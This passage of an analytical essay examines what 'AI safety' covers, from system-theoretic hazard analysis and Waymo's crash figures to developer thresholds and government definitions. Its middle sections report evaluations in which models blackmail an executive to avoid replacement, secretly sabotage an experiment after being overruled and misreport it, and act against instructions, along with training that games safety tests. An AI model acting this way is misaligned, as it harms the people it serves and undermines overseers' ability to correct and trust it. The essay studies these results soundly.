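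The supplier can act on such a pattern without controlling its customers. Omnilert's notifications can already include an alert's status, and the company could also require every recipient to acknowledge an alert's cancellation. The Knight Institute essay compares AI developers to carmakers, who have to allow for "ordinary abuse" of their vehicles even if the contract forbids it. AI developers can similarly prepare for common uses even if they can't foresee every use.

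### Cost, and participation without power

Gathering the information for an STPA analysis takes much longer than the analysis itself. In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), an earlier study of image generators, the lead researcher spent 10 to 12 hours applying STPA to one part of a system's development or use. To gather information on the insulin software, Rismani held monthly meetings with two researchers for eight months. For the image generators, she interviewed eight people and ran a workshop with fifteen.

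That much work is practical for a medical device that stays in use for years. It is much harder for a company that releases a new model every few months, especially if each release changes what the safeguards have to do. Analysts can save effort by starting with the worst losses and revising only the parts of the diagram that a new model affects. A small charity using a chatbot to answer letters probably shouldn't do a full STPA.

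Participation also takes resources, and organisations can easily reduce it to a formality. The Dutch city lacked the capacity to involve residents or civil society organisations in its assessment of fundamental rights, and de Troya and colleagues warn critics not to mistake a lack of resources for bad faith. Baltimore County's schools told the public how the gun detector worked and warned people not to bring objects that look like weapons. This informed families without giving them a say. The warning also wouldn't have helped a student carrying a bag of chips, who would have had no reason to think it looked like a weapon.

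A reasonable test of a workshop is whether participants can change anything, for example by adding a loss to the list or delaying a launch until someone has dealt with that loss. If they cannot, the workshop may mainly help an organisation claim that it consulted people.

In November 2026, Allen and three other students sued Omnilert, the county, its school board and individual officials, alleging that police handcuffed and searched all four of them. According to the Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them, they want a court to bar the county and its schools from using the detector until there are adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. An STPA could have identified the need for much the same procedures before the district switched the system on.

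## The case for treating technical failure as a problem of its own

The gun detector at Kenwood High School could mistake a bag of chips for a gun, but it could not hide the cancelled alert from the principal. An AI agent might be able to hide information like that. So someone can accept everything the Kenwood case teaches about notifications and training and still think that misbehaving models are a separate problem, one that better procedures won't solve and that needs its own specialists. Defenders of this view also argue that the problem should take priority, because one catastrophe could do more harm than all the incidents on record.

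### The nuclear analogy

Stephen Casper, a computer scientist then at MIT, argued against treating safety mainly as a technical problem in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (March 2025). Engineers have virtually solved what he calls the technical "nuclear alignment" problem, since reactors and bombs reliably do what their users want, whether that is making energy or destroying cities. He is glad that power plants rarely fail catastrophically, but the world is still in danger of nuclear war for institutional reasons.

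Casper expects AI to follow the same course. If it becomes transformative and humanity survives, either a small coalition will monopolise it or it will spread. He thinks it will spread, as nuclear weapons did after the 1940s, and that some leading developers will almost inevitably be malicious or reckless. Alignment would ensure safety only if the people in control were reliably benevolent and no catastrophe arose from the combined effects of many systems. Progress on alignment could increase the danger by speeding up development and making misuse more effective. He wants the field to concentrate on strengthening governments, making developers more accountable and preparing for disasters.

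The analogy is a good reply to anyone who thinks alignment would be enough, but it doesn't show that alignment is unimportant, because it starts from a technology whose engineers have already done the technical work. If reactors exploded every month, the risk of nuclear war would be no reason to neglect reactor safety. Bombs also don't pursue goals, and one commenter complained that Casper had left out the danger the field was founded to address, an AI system with goals of its own.

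### Necessary but not sufficient

Steven Byrnes, who works on technical alignment, replied under Casper's essay that practically every alignment researcher he can think of also talks about governance and competitive pressure, and asked whom Casper was arguing against. Byrnes considers alignment necessary but not sufficient. Without it, he expects more and more people to get hold of a recipe for powerful AI that doesn't care whether humans live or die, and to profit from using it. Institutions could forbid the recipe, but they would have no safe version to require instead.

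Casper answered that large parts of the field behave as if alignment were sufficient, even if they say otherwise. He also wrote that people are more likely than not "already sufficiently good" at alignment. Much of the disagreement depends on this claim, because more alignment research adds little if it is true. If it is false, the institutions he proposes would be enforcing standards that don't work.

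A later comment in the same exchange compares AI to virus research. It describes a laboratory in Wuhan that studies potential pandemic viruses under precautions weaker than biosafety level 4, the strictest available. The commenter still doesn't think inventing the strictest precautions was a waste of time, and wants one group of people to make them cheap and easy to use, another to press laboratories to adopt them, and a third to argue against doing such risky research at all.

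Technical work that makes a precaution less burdensome also helps with an institutional problem, because managers have less reason to skip the precaution. David Krueger, the speaker in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, gives an example of how large the burden could become. An organisation may take weeks to discuss its results and decide what to do next, while an AI system could take milliseconds, so a developer that keeps people involved will be at an enormous disadvantage against one that doesn't. Krueger dislikes the common term "alignment tax" because it suggests that a developer can pay a certain amount and be sure of getting an aligned system.

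Casper responded to the biosafety comparison by saying that he is glad such precautions exist and does not oppose alignment solutions. He objected that leading companies give alignment more attention than its usefulness justifies. By then, the two sides mostly disagreed about how much of each kind of work to do.

### Are existing methods good enough?

Casper gave more of his reasons in a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about AI catastrophe. He described three recent failures: a version of ChatGPT flattered its users so much that it sometimes coached them towards suicide, the chatbot Grok praised Hitler, and Grok later let users make fake nude images of other people. He said researchers understood the causes of the first two well enough by the end of 2023 to prevent them, and preventing the third required only a decision not to offer the feature. He guessed that for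 every catastrophe that surprises a careful, well-meaning developer, 10 or 100 will come from people who ignored best practice or wanted to cause harm.

These incidents support his claim that companies fail to use the methods they have, but they are much weaker evidence about whether those methods would control an agent that deceives its supervisors. Casper notes that none of the incidents involved such deception, or even an agent carrying out a complex task. His ratio of 10 or 100 to one extrapolates from incidents with chatbots to future catastrophes.

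By the time of the interview he had become more opposed to alignment research. He told Shapira that he would like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals, and that he supports pausing AI development. He still spends about half his time on technical work, trying to build safeguards that keep working when someone retrains an openly available model on harmful data. This is consistent with his opposition to alignment research, because the safeguards target misuse rather than a model's obedience to its developer. Governance can also depend on such engineering, since a law requiring tamper-resistant safeguards would achieve little if nobody knew how to build them.

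### Would very capable AI change the institutions?

Another commenter on Casper's essay denies that the institutional struggle would go on forever. This person expects AI to become vastly more competent than people within a few decades, and thinks greater intelligence can solve most coordination problems. Humanity would hand over to some kind of successor, and whether that successor shared our preferences would be in large part a technical question. On this view, people working on today's institutional difficulties are working on problems that will soon be obsolete.

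Casper doubts that normal institutions will lose control in this way, and he worries that people can use the idea to justify harmful actions. The commenter replied that the argument doesn't require a small group to seize power. Governments also had to change how they worked when democracy and the internet spread.

Krueger's thought experiment in *Sociotechnical AI safety* suggests the opposite. If everybody woke up tomorrow a thousand times smarter, he says, our current laws and norms would be inadequate, because many people would start exploiting flaws they aren't smart enough to exploit today. A tax authority with brilliant AI advisers would face tax avoiders with equally brilliant ones. More intelligence probably helps when people fail to cooperate because they are confused, but it helps less when their interests conflict, as in an arms race that both countries fully understand.

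Even if the commenter is right about the timing, today's institutions would decide who builds the successor systems and whose preferences count. They would have to make those decisions before the systems were smart enough to improve the institutions.

### Models that misbehave in tests

The most widely reported evidence that models can act against their operators comes from *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), an Anthropic report from June 2025. *The Ghost in the Grammar* (Costa, 2026) examines its best-known experiment. Lynch et al. gave each model the role of "Alex", an agent that monitored a fictional company's emails and had the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. The model could learn from the emails that an executive called Kyle planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair with an employee.

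Many models threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle called off the replacement, though nobody had told them to blackmail anyone. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made the threat in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek R1 in 79%.

These rates don't show how often a model would do this in ordinary use, because the researchers revised the scenario repeatedly to make harmful behaviour more likely and tried to make blackmail seem the only way for the model to protect its goal. They did establish that models from several developers could produce this behaviour without a malicious user.

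A sociotechnical analyst would add that the fictional company made some poor decisions. It let an agent read everyone's email and send messages without approval. Requiring a person to approve each message would probably have stopped the threat. But the company would have had to know that it needed this rule, and before such experiments few managers would have thought that office software might blackmail someone.

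### Intentions and stories

Costa, a Brazilian philosopher, accepts the results but objects to how the researchers describe them. A "blackmail rate" of 96% suggests that something inside the model chose blackmail 96 times out of 100. She thinks the researchers measured how likely a particular text is to follow from a particular story. A language model produces text piece by piece, calculating which continuations are probable. The emails contained a threat, a secret and a deadline, and every model continued the plot in much the same way. Costa attributes this similarity to coherence with the story rather than a shared desire to survive.

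She also warns that talk of scheming machines lets people avoid responsibility. It would be like saying that the atomic bomb went off by itself "in a crisis of misalignment".

Anthropic later reached a diagnosis close to hers. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that Claude treated the scenario as the beginning of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned before its safety training, probably largely from science fiction, about how AI assistants behave in such stories. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training a model on fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced misbehaviour, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

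If this explanation is right, Costa has a good case against saying that these models wish to preserve themselves. But her argument makes little difference to someone who receives the threat. An agent with access to a real email account can send a real message, whether it was pursuing a goal or continuing a story. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the same point about catastrophes in general, that dangerous behaviour doesn't require a malevolent machine.

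Why a model resorts to blackmail matters for prevention. If it does so because a scenario resembles fiction, a company might see very little blackmail in routine work and then a lot in an unusual crisis. That would make a long record of good behaviour less reassuring.

### Newer models and new failures

Models have improved on the original tests. According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the company's agentic misalignment evaluations.

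In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other failures in newer models. In one simulation, an agent working for an AI company had objected to an experiment, and the project's leader had overruled it. The researchers ran the simulation 20 times with each of 12 models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one. The other ten models never did so in 200 runs, although they often blocked or changed the work without permission and told the team they had done so.

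The researchers caution against ranking models by these figures, partly because they developed the scenario while testing it on a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. A scenario tailored to another model might have elicited the interference from that model instead. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's output mentioned that it might be in a test. The model interfered secretly in seven of those runs and in four of the other eight, so suspicion of a test doesn't obviously explain the behaviour.

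In the clearest case, the agent reported that everything had gone normally. It admitted what it had done only after the project's leader asked whether the team had run the approved version and whether the summary left out any changes. Her questions were an organisational safeguard that worked. They might have failed if the agent had lied in reply, and the team would then have needed another way to check its work, such as a log the agent couldn't alter.

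Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, discusses a paper by Anthropic researchers who found that a model's errors vary more from one attempt to the next as tasks get harder. The researchers predict that AI will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If they are right, the case for a separate discipline is weaker, because system safety already deals with unpredictable components.

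Kinne doubts that the measurements support this prediction, because they compare a model's answers with the correct answers to test questions, and open-ended work often has no answer key. She is more worried about "epistemic drift", in which a model remains consistent and passes its checks while its outputs gradually move away from the truth. As evidence that checks can miss serious problems, she cites a study of nearly 1,000 AI medical devices in which 43% of recalls came within a year of authorisation. A device that was faulty from the start could also be recalled within a year, so this isn't evidence of drift in particular. Kinne also has a commercial interest, since she founded a company with a method for detecting drift, but her criticism of the measurements doesn't depend on her theory.

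### What a narrow target makes possible

A field that tries to prevent every kind of harm may find it hard to tell whether it is making progress. Progress toward a narrower aim is easier to measure. Kutasov and colleagues, for example, tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured its average rate of misbehavior across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

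| Extra training | Misbehaviour in tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much text | About 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | About 1% |

The advice conversations needed about 1/28 as much text as the method above them in the table. They were also much less like the tests, which gives more reason to hope that the improvement carries over to new situations. A team responsible for AI's effects on society as a whole could hardly have run such a clean comparison.

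In the same experiments, training on scenarios that resembled the tests improved the scores without reducing misbehaviour in a broader set of tests. Kutasov and colleagues call this risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect. They say that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on such scenarios, so Haiku 4.5's perfect score is much less impressive than that of Claude Opus 4.5, which didn't have this training. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests either, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Kutasov and colleagues say that even Opus 4.5's score of 0% doesn't guarantee safety.

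Specialisation can also be a sensible choice for individuals. One commenter on Casper's essay broadly shares his view of the problem but works on technical safety, where they have most to offer, and gives almost all their donations to AI governance. Another points out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, has moved from technical alignment to governance, and guesses that 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, now steers people about equally towards technical work and towards governance and outreach.

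Examples like these suggest that the people most worried about AI catastrophe have become less exclusively technical, but they don't show that the specialists learn from one another. A technical researcher who donates to governance groups may still never meet anyone who has watched a caseworker use an algorithm. Krueger, who wants much more technical work in support of governance, says in *Sociotechnical AI safety* that as far as he can tell, nobody in his community understands the AI ethics community very well.

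### Whose values count as safety

Broad definitions of safety bring in political disputes. In January 2026 US defence chief Pete Hegseth said that AI is responsible if it accepts that his department exists for "warfighting, not the advancement of social or political ideology". Costa takes this as an indirect criticism of Anthropic. In the same month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the use of powerful AI for large-scale domestic surveillance or mass propaganda a "red line". If safety includes protecting democracy, what it requires depends on whether Hegseth or Amodei defines it.

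Both would presumably object to a model that secretly sabotages the work it is given. A defender of the narrower field can argue that research on this kind of problem is more likely to survive a change of government, and that rival countries may be able to cooperate on it even when they disagree about nearly everything else.

This is a good practical argument for keeping some research narrow. But it doesn't remove politics from that research, because people who agree on a general rule can still disagree about particular cases. Lynch and colleagues also simulated a founder who was closing his company and wanted an AI agent to send investors a figure that concealed a payment to himself. In some runs the agent helped him. In another it passed information to a lawyer and warned the investors, although he had told it to stop. The researchers treat both responses as failures, but an investor might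 well be grateful for the warning.

Anthropic deals with such cases through a document it calls a constitution, which describes the values and character it wants Claude to have. The training that worked so well against blackmail taught the model to follow this document. So someone at Anthropic had to decide what a good agent does when its user is a crook, which is as much a moral and political question as a technical one.

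Casper suspects that companies emphasise alignment partly out of self-interest. They tell the public to fear the AI rather than the companies, and building the aligned systems they say are needed could bring them trillions of dollars and great political power. Outsiders therefore have reason to check what companies say about their priorities. But this self-interest isn't evidence that the technical problem is imaginary, since a company can profit from working on a real danger.

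### Rare catastrophes and frequent harms

The argument from severity compares expected harm, which is the size of each harm multiplied by the number expected in a year. Suppose AI causes 1,000 harms of size 1 every year, and there is also a 1% chance each year of a catastrophe of size 1,000,000. The expected harm is then 1,000 a year from the smaller harms and 10,000 a year from the catastrophe.

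| | Expected number a year | Size of each | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent harms | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Catastrophe, 1% chance a year | 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Catastrophe, 0.01% chance a year | 0.0001 | 1,000,000 | 100 |

If the catastrophe has a 1% probability, it accounts for ten times as much expected harm as all the frequent harms together. At 0.1% the two are equal, and at 0.01% the catastrophe accounts for a tenth as much.

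We can't easily learn from experience which row is right. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year, there is about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. If it is 0.01%, that chance is 99.9%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be only slight evidence for the lower figure. It would take about 300 such years before a yearly risk of 1% began to look implausible, and the technology will change before then. So we can't use counts of past incidents to refute someone who is mainly worried about extinction.

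Estimates of the risk are mostly personal judgements. Casper told Shapira that he puts the overall (not yearly) probability of doom at 5% to 10%, while Shapira puts it at around 50%. Casper thinks 5% to 10% is enough to make preventing extinction the top priority. Shapira said that if he believed that estimate, he would start to favour faster progress, because he thinks nuclear war is at least as likely to destroy humanity in the next century and good AI might help prevent it.

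As Casper says, how far our actions can change the probability of a harm matters more in deciding where to spend money than how large the expected harm is. In the example with a 1% risk, suppose a programme could either halve the frequent harms, preventing 500 units of expected harm a year, or lower the yearly chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.99%, preventing 100. Halving the frequent harms would then be the better choice. If research could instead cut the chance of catastrophe to 0.9%, it would prevent 1,000 units and be the better choice.

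Severity alone doesn't favour technical research either, because a catastrophe may have other causes. Suppose the 1% covers catastrophes of every origin and that Casper's lower ratio is right, with ten due to recklessness or malice for each one that surprises a careful developer. Catastrophes that surprise careful developers then account for about 900 of the 10,000 units, slightly less than the frequent harms. But some of the other ten would probably also involve misaligned models, released by people who skipped the precautions. Technical research could still help prevent those by making the precautions cheaper, and regulation could make them compulsory.

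### Catastrophe without malfunction

Someone can worry deeply about extinction without holding the error-based conception. Besides misaligned AI, Sienicki and Sienicki describe routes to catastrophe through harmful use, organisational failure and competition between developers. Harmful use may begin with a system that works as intended. They also distinguish extinction from a permanent collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people lose any real influence over the future but may remain alive and prosperous.

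Disempowerment can begin without a disaster. In the version Casper discussed with Shapira, people have little reason to get up in the morning and no economic power. They depend on the goodwill of whoever rules, and have no leverage if it runs out. Kulveit and colleagues argued for taking "gradual disempowerment" seriously in 2025, and Casper's essay cites them on systemic risks. Kasirzadeh, who worked on both large reviews of safety papers, calls existential risk "accumulative" when it builds up through many smaller harms.

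These scenarios need as much scrutiny as the ones about rogue machines. Sienicki and Sienicki insist on separate evidence for each step towards a permanent loss of control. Delegating decisions to AI isn't disempowerment as long as people can overrule the system, replace it and change the rules. A city that lets software decide welfare claims can still reverse course if it keeps caseworkers who can do the job. Dismissing them all would make that harder, but the city could train new ones, so even this is far from a permanent loss of control.

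Better alignment might not prevent such an outcome, and it leaves open whom AI systems should obey. Krueger suggests in *Sociotechnical AI safety* that systems aligned with their developer would concentrate power to an extreme degree, while those aligned with each user might produce something closer to anarchy. He thinks people might be able to adapt their norms to the second situation if it came about smoothly enough.

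Critch's warning that alignment researchers must think about how others will apply their work covers these cases. One could answer that if an AI destroys the world by obeying the wrong people, alignment has succeeded and something else has failed, though that is partly a matter of definition. A more substantial answer is that a researcher may think badly specified goals are much more likely to cause disaster than obedience to bad people. For that researcher, making AI more obedient is a reasonable bet even without a detailed theory of who will use it.

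It could be a good bet, but it depends on a judgement about society as well as one about machines. The researcher has to believe that the people who control the most powerful systems will mostly use them well, or that others can stop them if they don't.

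## What claims of safety have covered in practice

Companies and governments call AI systems safe even though researchers have not agreed on what the word should cover. A reader can judge how much such a claim means by asking which losses it covers, who would suffer them, which use of the system it applies to, what the system is being compared with, and who made the judgement. Published claims range from those that answer all five questions to those that answer almost none.

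### The email and the web page

Developers often test a model before release and then describe the model itself as safe. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, asking whether a model is safe makes sense only once someone has specified how people will use it.

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may mention only an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click for details. The harm comes from the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. To be sure of never writing a phishing email, a model would have to refuse to write emails at all.

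Similarly, a propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. On biological weapons, they argue that most of the questions a terrorist would ask concern synthetic biology in general, and that the hard part is the laboratory work. Hong and colleagues' later trial with novices fits this view.

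They therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model. Email scanners already catch phishing whether a person or a machine wrote it. A company that hosts a model can also review an account's whole history of requests, whereas the model has to judge each one as it arrives.

The title of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is broader than its argument, which they limit mainly to misuse. They say it applies less strongly to bias, accidents and reward hacking, and they accept that models should refuse to produce sexual images of children, because those images are harmful however they are used. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, objects to blanket statements in either direction and argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably agree with much of this, since they say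 aligning and testing models is useful.

Where a safeguard belongs depends largely on how much harm comes from refusing harmless requests. A model that refused to write any emails would be useless to most customers, but refusing all requests for nude images would do most developers little harm, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider that a worthwhile tradeoff. Their argument also depends on how much context the model has. An AI agent that writes the email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords has enough context to recognise the crime, though a careful criminal could still divide the work between several accounts.

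When a developer reports that its model refuses nearly all harmful requests, the result mostly concerns requests that look harmful. It is good evidence of how the model responds to someone who openly asks for a bomb recipe, but weak evidence of how it responds when someone asks for a polite email they intend to misuse.

### Waymo's crash figures

A precise safety claim is much easier to make about a driverless taxi because the taxi has one main use. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 and had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The rate was 0.67 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, or 841 fewer crashes in total.

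Waymo answers most of the five questions. The loss is an injury to anyone involved in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars. The use is driverless travel on surface streets in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. The comparison is with the average human driver in those areas, with the human figures weighted towards the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo made the calculation itself, but it publishes the data so that others can repeat it, and its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed papers.

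Police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes between human drivers, so Waymo raises the human rate to allow for them, which increases the reduction it reports. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be about 74%. Crashes in which an airbag inflated also fell by 82%, with no such adjustment.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that Waymo lists among its partners, made its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers over about 50 million miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives the results by city.

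| | Waymo's analysis: fewer injury crashes | IIHS study: lower crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| All areas studied | 82% | 68% |
| Phoenix | 71% | 76% |
| Los Angeles | 65% | 71% |
| San Francisco | 90% | 35% |

The two studies cover different mileage and don't count the same crashes, so their figures needn't match. San Francisco still stands out, because Waymo's injury rate there, 0.67 per million miles, is close to its rates elsewhere, but its estimate of the human rate is 6.71, more than twice the figure for Los Angeles or Phoenix. The 90% figure therefore depends heavily on the estimate of how human drivers would have done on the same streets. Both studies support the claim that Waymo's cars crash less often than people do, but the size of the advantage in San Francisco is much less certain than a single percentage suggests.

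Waymo is fairly open about what its figures leave out. It doesn't report deaths separately, because its cars haven't driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison. It excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed, because police records of human crashes leave out such vehicles too. The human average used for comparison also includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone, and a sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard to beat.

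The company also says the crash figures aren't meant to establish whether its cars are "safe enough". It makes that judgment before releasing new software, using a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses no unreasonable risk.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

The human figures and Waymo's comparison both exclude freeways. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety. According to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

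Waymo replied that the construction incidents had involved no collisions or injuries. That is relevant to losses, but the department was concerned with a hazard. A car driving through a closed lane can kill a road worker if one is standing in its path. If Waymo had included freeways in its crash figures, these incidents would have added miles but no injuries, making its record look slightly better.

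Similar incidents had also happened before. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo stopped freeway rides in May 2026, filed a recall report in June describing more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones, and resumed the rides later in the year. Rivers (2026) describes the recall that followed the freeway ban in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo's documents list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet, and the only remedy so far is to keep them off freeways.

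These incidents don't show that Waymo is worse than people at avoiding closed lanes, because human drivers also enter roadworks by mistake and nobody has published a comparable rate for them. But human drivers differ from one another, whereas when three cars running the same software enter the same closure, the cause is probably a weakness that thousands of other cars have too.

A crash count would miss some losses on any kind of road. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, mentions videos of Waymo cars stuck between railway crossings and stopped at intersections during a power cut. If a stationary car delayed an ambulance and the patient died as a result, Waymo's figures would not include the death.

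The 82% figure and the ban are compatible, because Waymo can be much safer than the average driver on the streets it studied and still have an unsolved problem on freeways. Potter notes that the company has relied on its crash record in earlier disputes. That record is relevant when a city wants to restrict taxis on its streets, but it couldn't show whether they should drive past road crews at freeway speed.

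### Thresholds for a general-purpose model

A developer of general-purpose models can't copy Waymo's approach, because its models have no single use to measure and often no human rate to compare with. Instead, leading developers set thresholds for particular dangers and report whether a new model has reached them, usually in a document called a system card.

In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treats the model as having reached the company's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns known kinds of weapons. A higher threshold concerns novel ones, and in November Anthropic judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed it.

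| | Waymo's crash figure | Anthropic's weapons thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Injury in a crash | Mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon |
| Who would suffer it | Anyone involved in the crash | The public |
| Use | Driverless travel on surface streets in five areas | Any attempt to get help with such a weapon |
| Compared with | Average human drivers in the same areas | A level of danger that Anthropic defined |
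| Who judged | Waymo, with data others can reanalyse | Anthropic |

The loss on the right is far larger and there are no past cases to count, so Anthropic has to infer the danger from tests. Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that tests can be a poor guide. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the company's judgement about Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

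Anthropic also publishes risk reports that cover more than one model. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, goes through the one from August 2026. Its headings include misalignment in high-stakes settings, the replacement of the company's researchers by AI, and biological and chemical weapons. Others concern the company's own practices, such as an instance in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. This goes beyond evaluating models to how the developer supervises its own systems, but it does not extend to organisations that use the model, such as a hospital or police force.

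These thresholds are for catastrophe, and many of the harms described in earlier sections would not come near them. A model could help a landlord screen out tenants unlawfully, or leave a patient at home with a brain haemorrhage, without getting closer to a weapons threshold. A developer may also test for such harms, but a bad result doesn't have the same consequences as crossing a threshold.

In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, says that Anthropic's policy has focused on possible future catastrophes at the expense of harm from current systems, including ordinary chatbot errors. She considers this a basic fault in the company's approach. Anthropic could answer that the policy is meant to address catastrophic risk. That is a fair defence of the thresholds, but it also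 means that a model below them is "safe" only with respect to a short list of disasters.

A threshold also matters less if crossing it doesn't oblige anyone to act. In early 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links safeguards to what its models can do. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reads the revision as taking back the company's commitment not to release potentially unsafe models, and as leaving no gate that a model must pass before release. He adds that Anthropic still makes a firmer commitment for when it is ahead of its competitors. Readers of a system card now learn how dangerous Anthropic believes a model is, but they can't infer from its release alone that the company considers the danger acceptable in absolute terms.

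### What governments meant by safety

Governments have used "safety" to cover quite different harms. *Contesting AI Safety*, published by Tech Policy Press, compares two American documents. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated safety as keeping the risks of a system's normal operation acceptable, and counted discrimination as one of those risks. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor later vetoed, addressed models that might cause mass casualties or enormous financial damage.

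A model could satisfy either document and fail the other. A hiring program that unfairly rejects women would breach the Blueprint but couldn't plausibly cause the disasters covered by SB 1047. A carefully audited, unbiased model that explained how to disable a power grid might satisfy the Blueprint but fail SB 1047. In the article, Victor Zhenyi Wang calls safety a "boundary object", an idea loose enough for groups with different aims to cooperate around. This helps politicians build a coalition, but a citizen who hears that the government is making AI safe can't tell which kind of safety it means.

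The British government's choice of experts in 2023 suggested that it saw AI safety mainly as a technical problem. That September, shortly before Britain hosted the first AI safety summit, the government's Frontier AI Taskforce published a progress report that called technical evaluations "critical" and asked for more technical experts and organisations to help. It also announced an advisory board drawn from AI research and national security. In *A shrinking path to safety*, Vallor and Luger (2023) agreed that the government needed technical expertise but thought it was repeating an old mistake by looking for little else.

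The evidence here comes from technologies other than AI. Engineers designed seat belts around crash-test dummies shaped like the average man, and women died in crashes at higher rates than men. During the Covid pandemic, pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, often failed to detect dangerously low levels in darker-skinned patients.

Both products had technical faults with technical remedies, such as more varied dummies and better calibration. The examples therefore don't show that safety is, as Vallor and Luger put it, a human concern and "not a technical one". Like the hospital program that overlooked sick Black patients, they support the narrower claim that engineers can precisely measure an error once they know which groups to test, and that people outside engineering may be the first to notice which groups are missing.

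Vallor and Luger also asked who would decide which harms counted as "significant", and whose "values and intentions" an advanced system should follow. The summit's organisers had used both terms as if their meaning were settled. A chemist can estimate how many people a nerve agent would kill, but has no special authority to say whether wrongly refusing people benefits is serious enough for the same agenda.

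The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The government's founding document listed biased outputs, discrimination and effects on democracy among the things the institute would evaluate, along with dangerous capabilities and loss of control. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. They said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

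The new name is arguably more accurate, even if one regrets the change. An institute that calls itself a safety institute but doesn't study discrimination invites the public to assume that somebody has dealt with it. The new name makes the gap easier to see but doesn't fill it, so it doesn't help people whom algorithms treat unfairly.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A 2026 dispute over the limits of AI safety began without a malfunction. Anthropic, which describes itself as an AI safety and research company, signed a contract with the US Department of Defense in June 2025 to bring its models into military and intelligence work. According to Costa, it became public in February 2026 that the Pentagon had used Anthropic's model Claude, probably through the software company Palantir, in the operation that captured Nicolás Maduro in Caracas. Venezuela's defence ministry said that 83 people died.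 Anthropic's usage policy prohibits using Claude for violence, weapons development or surveillance.

Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Two courts have since reached different results under different laws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026):

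- In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.
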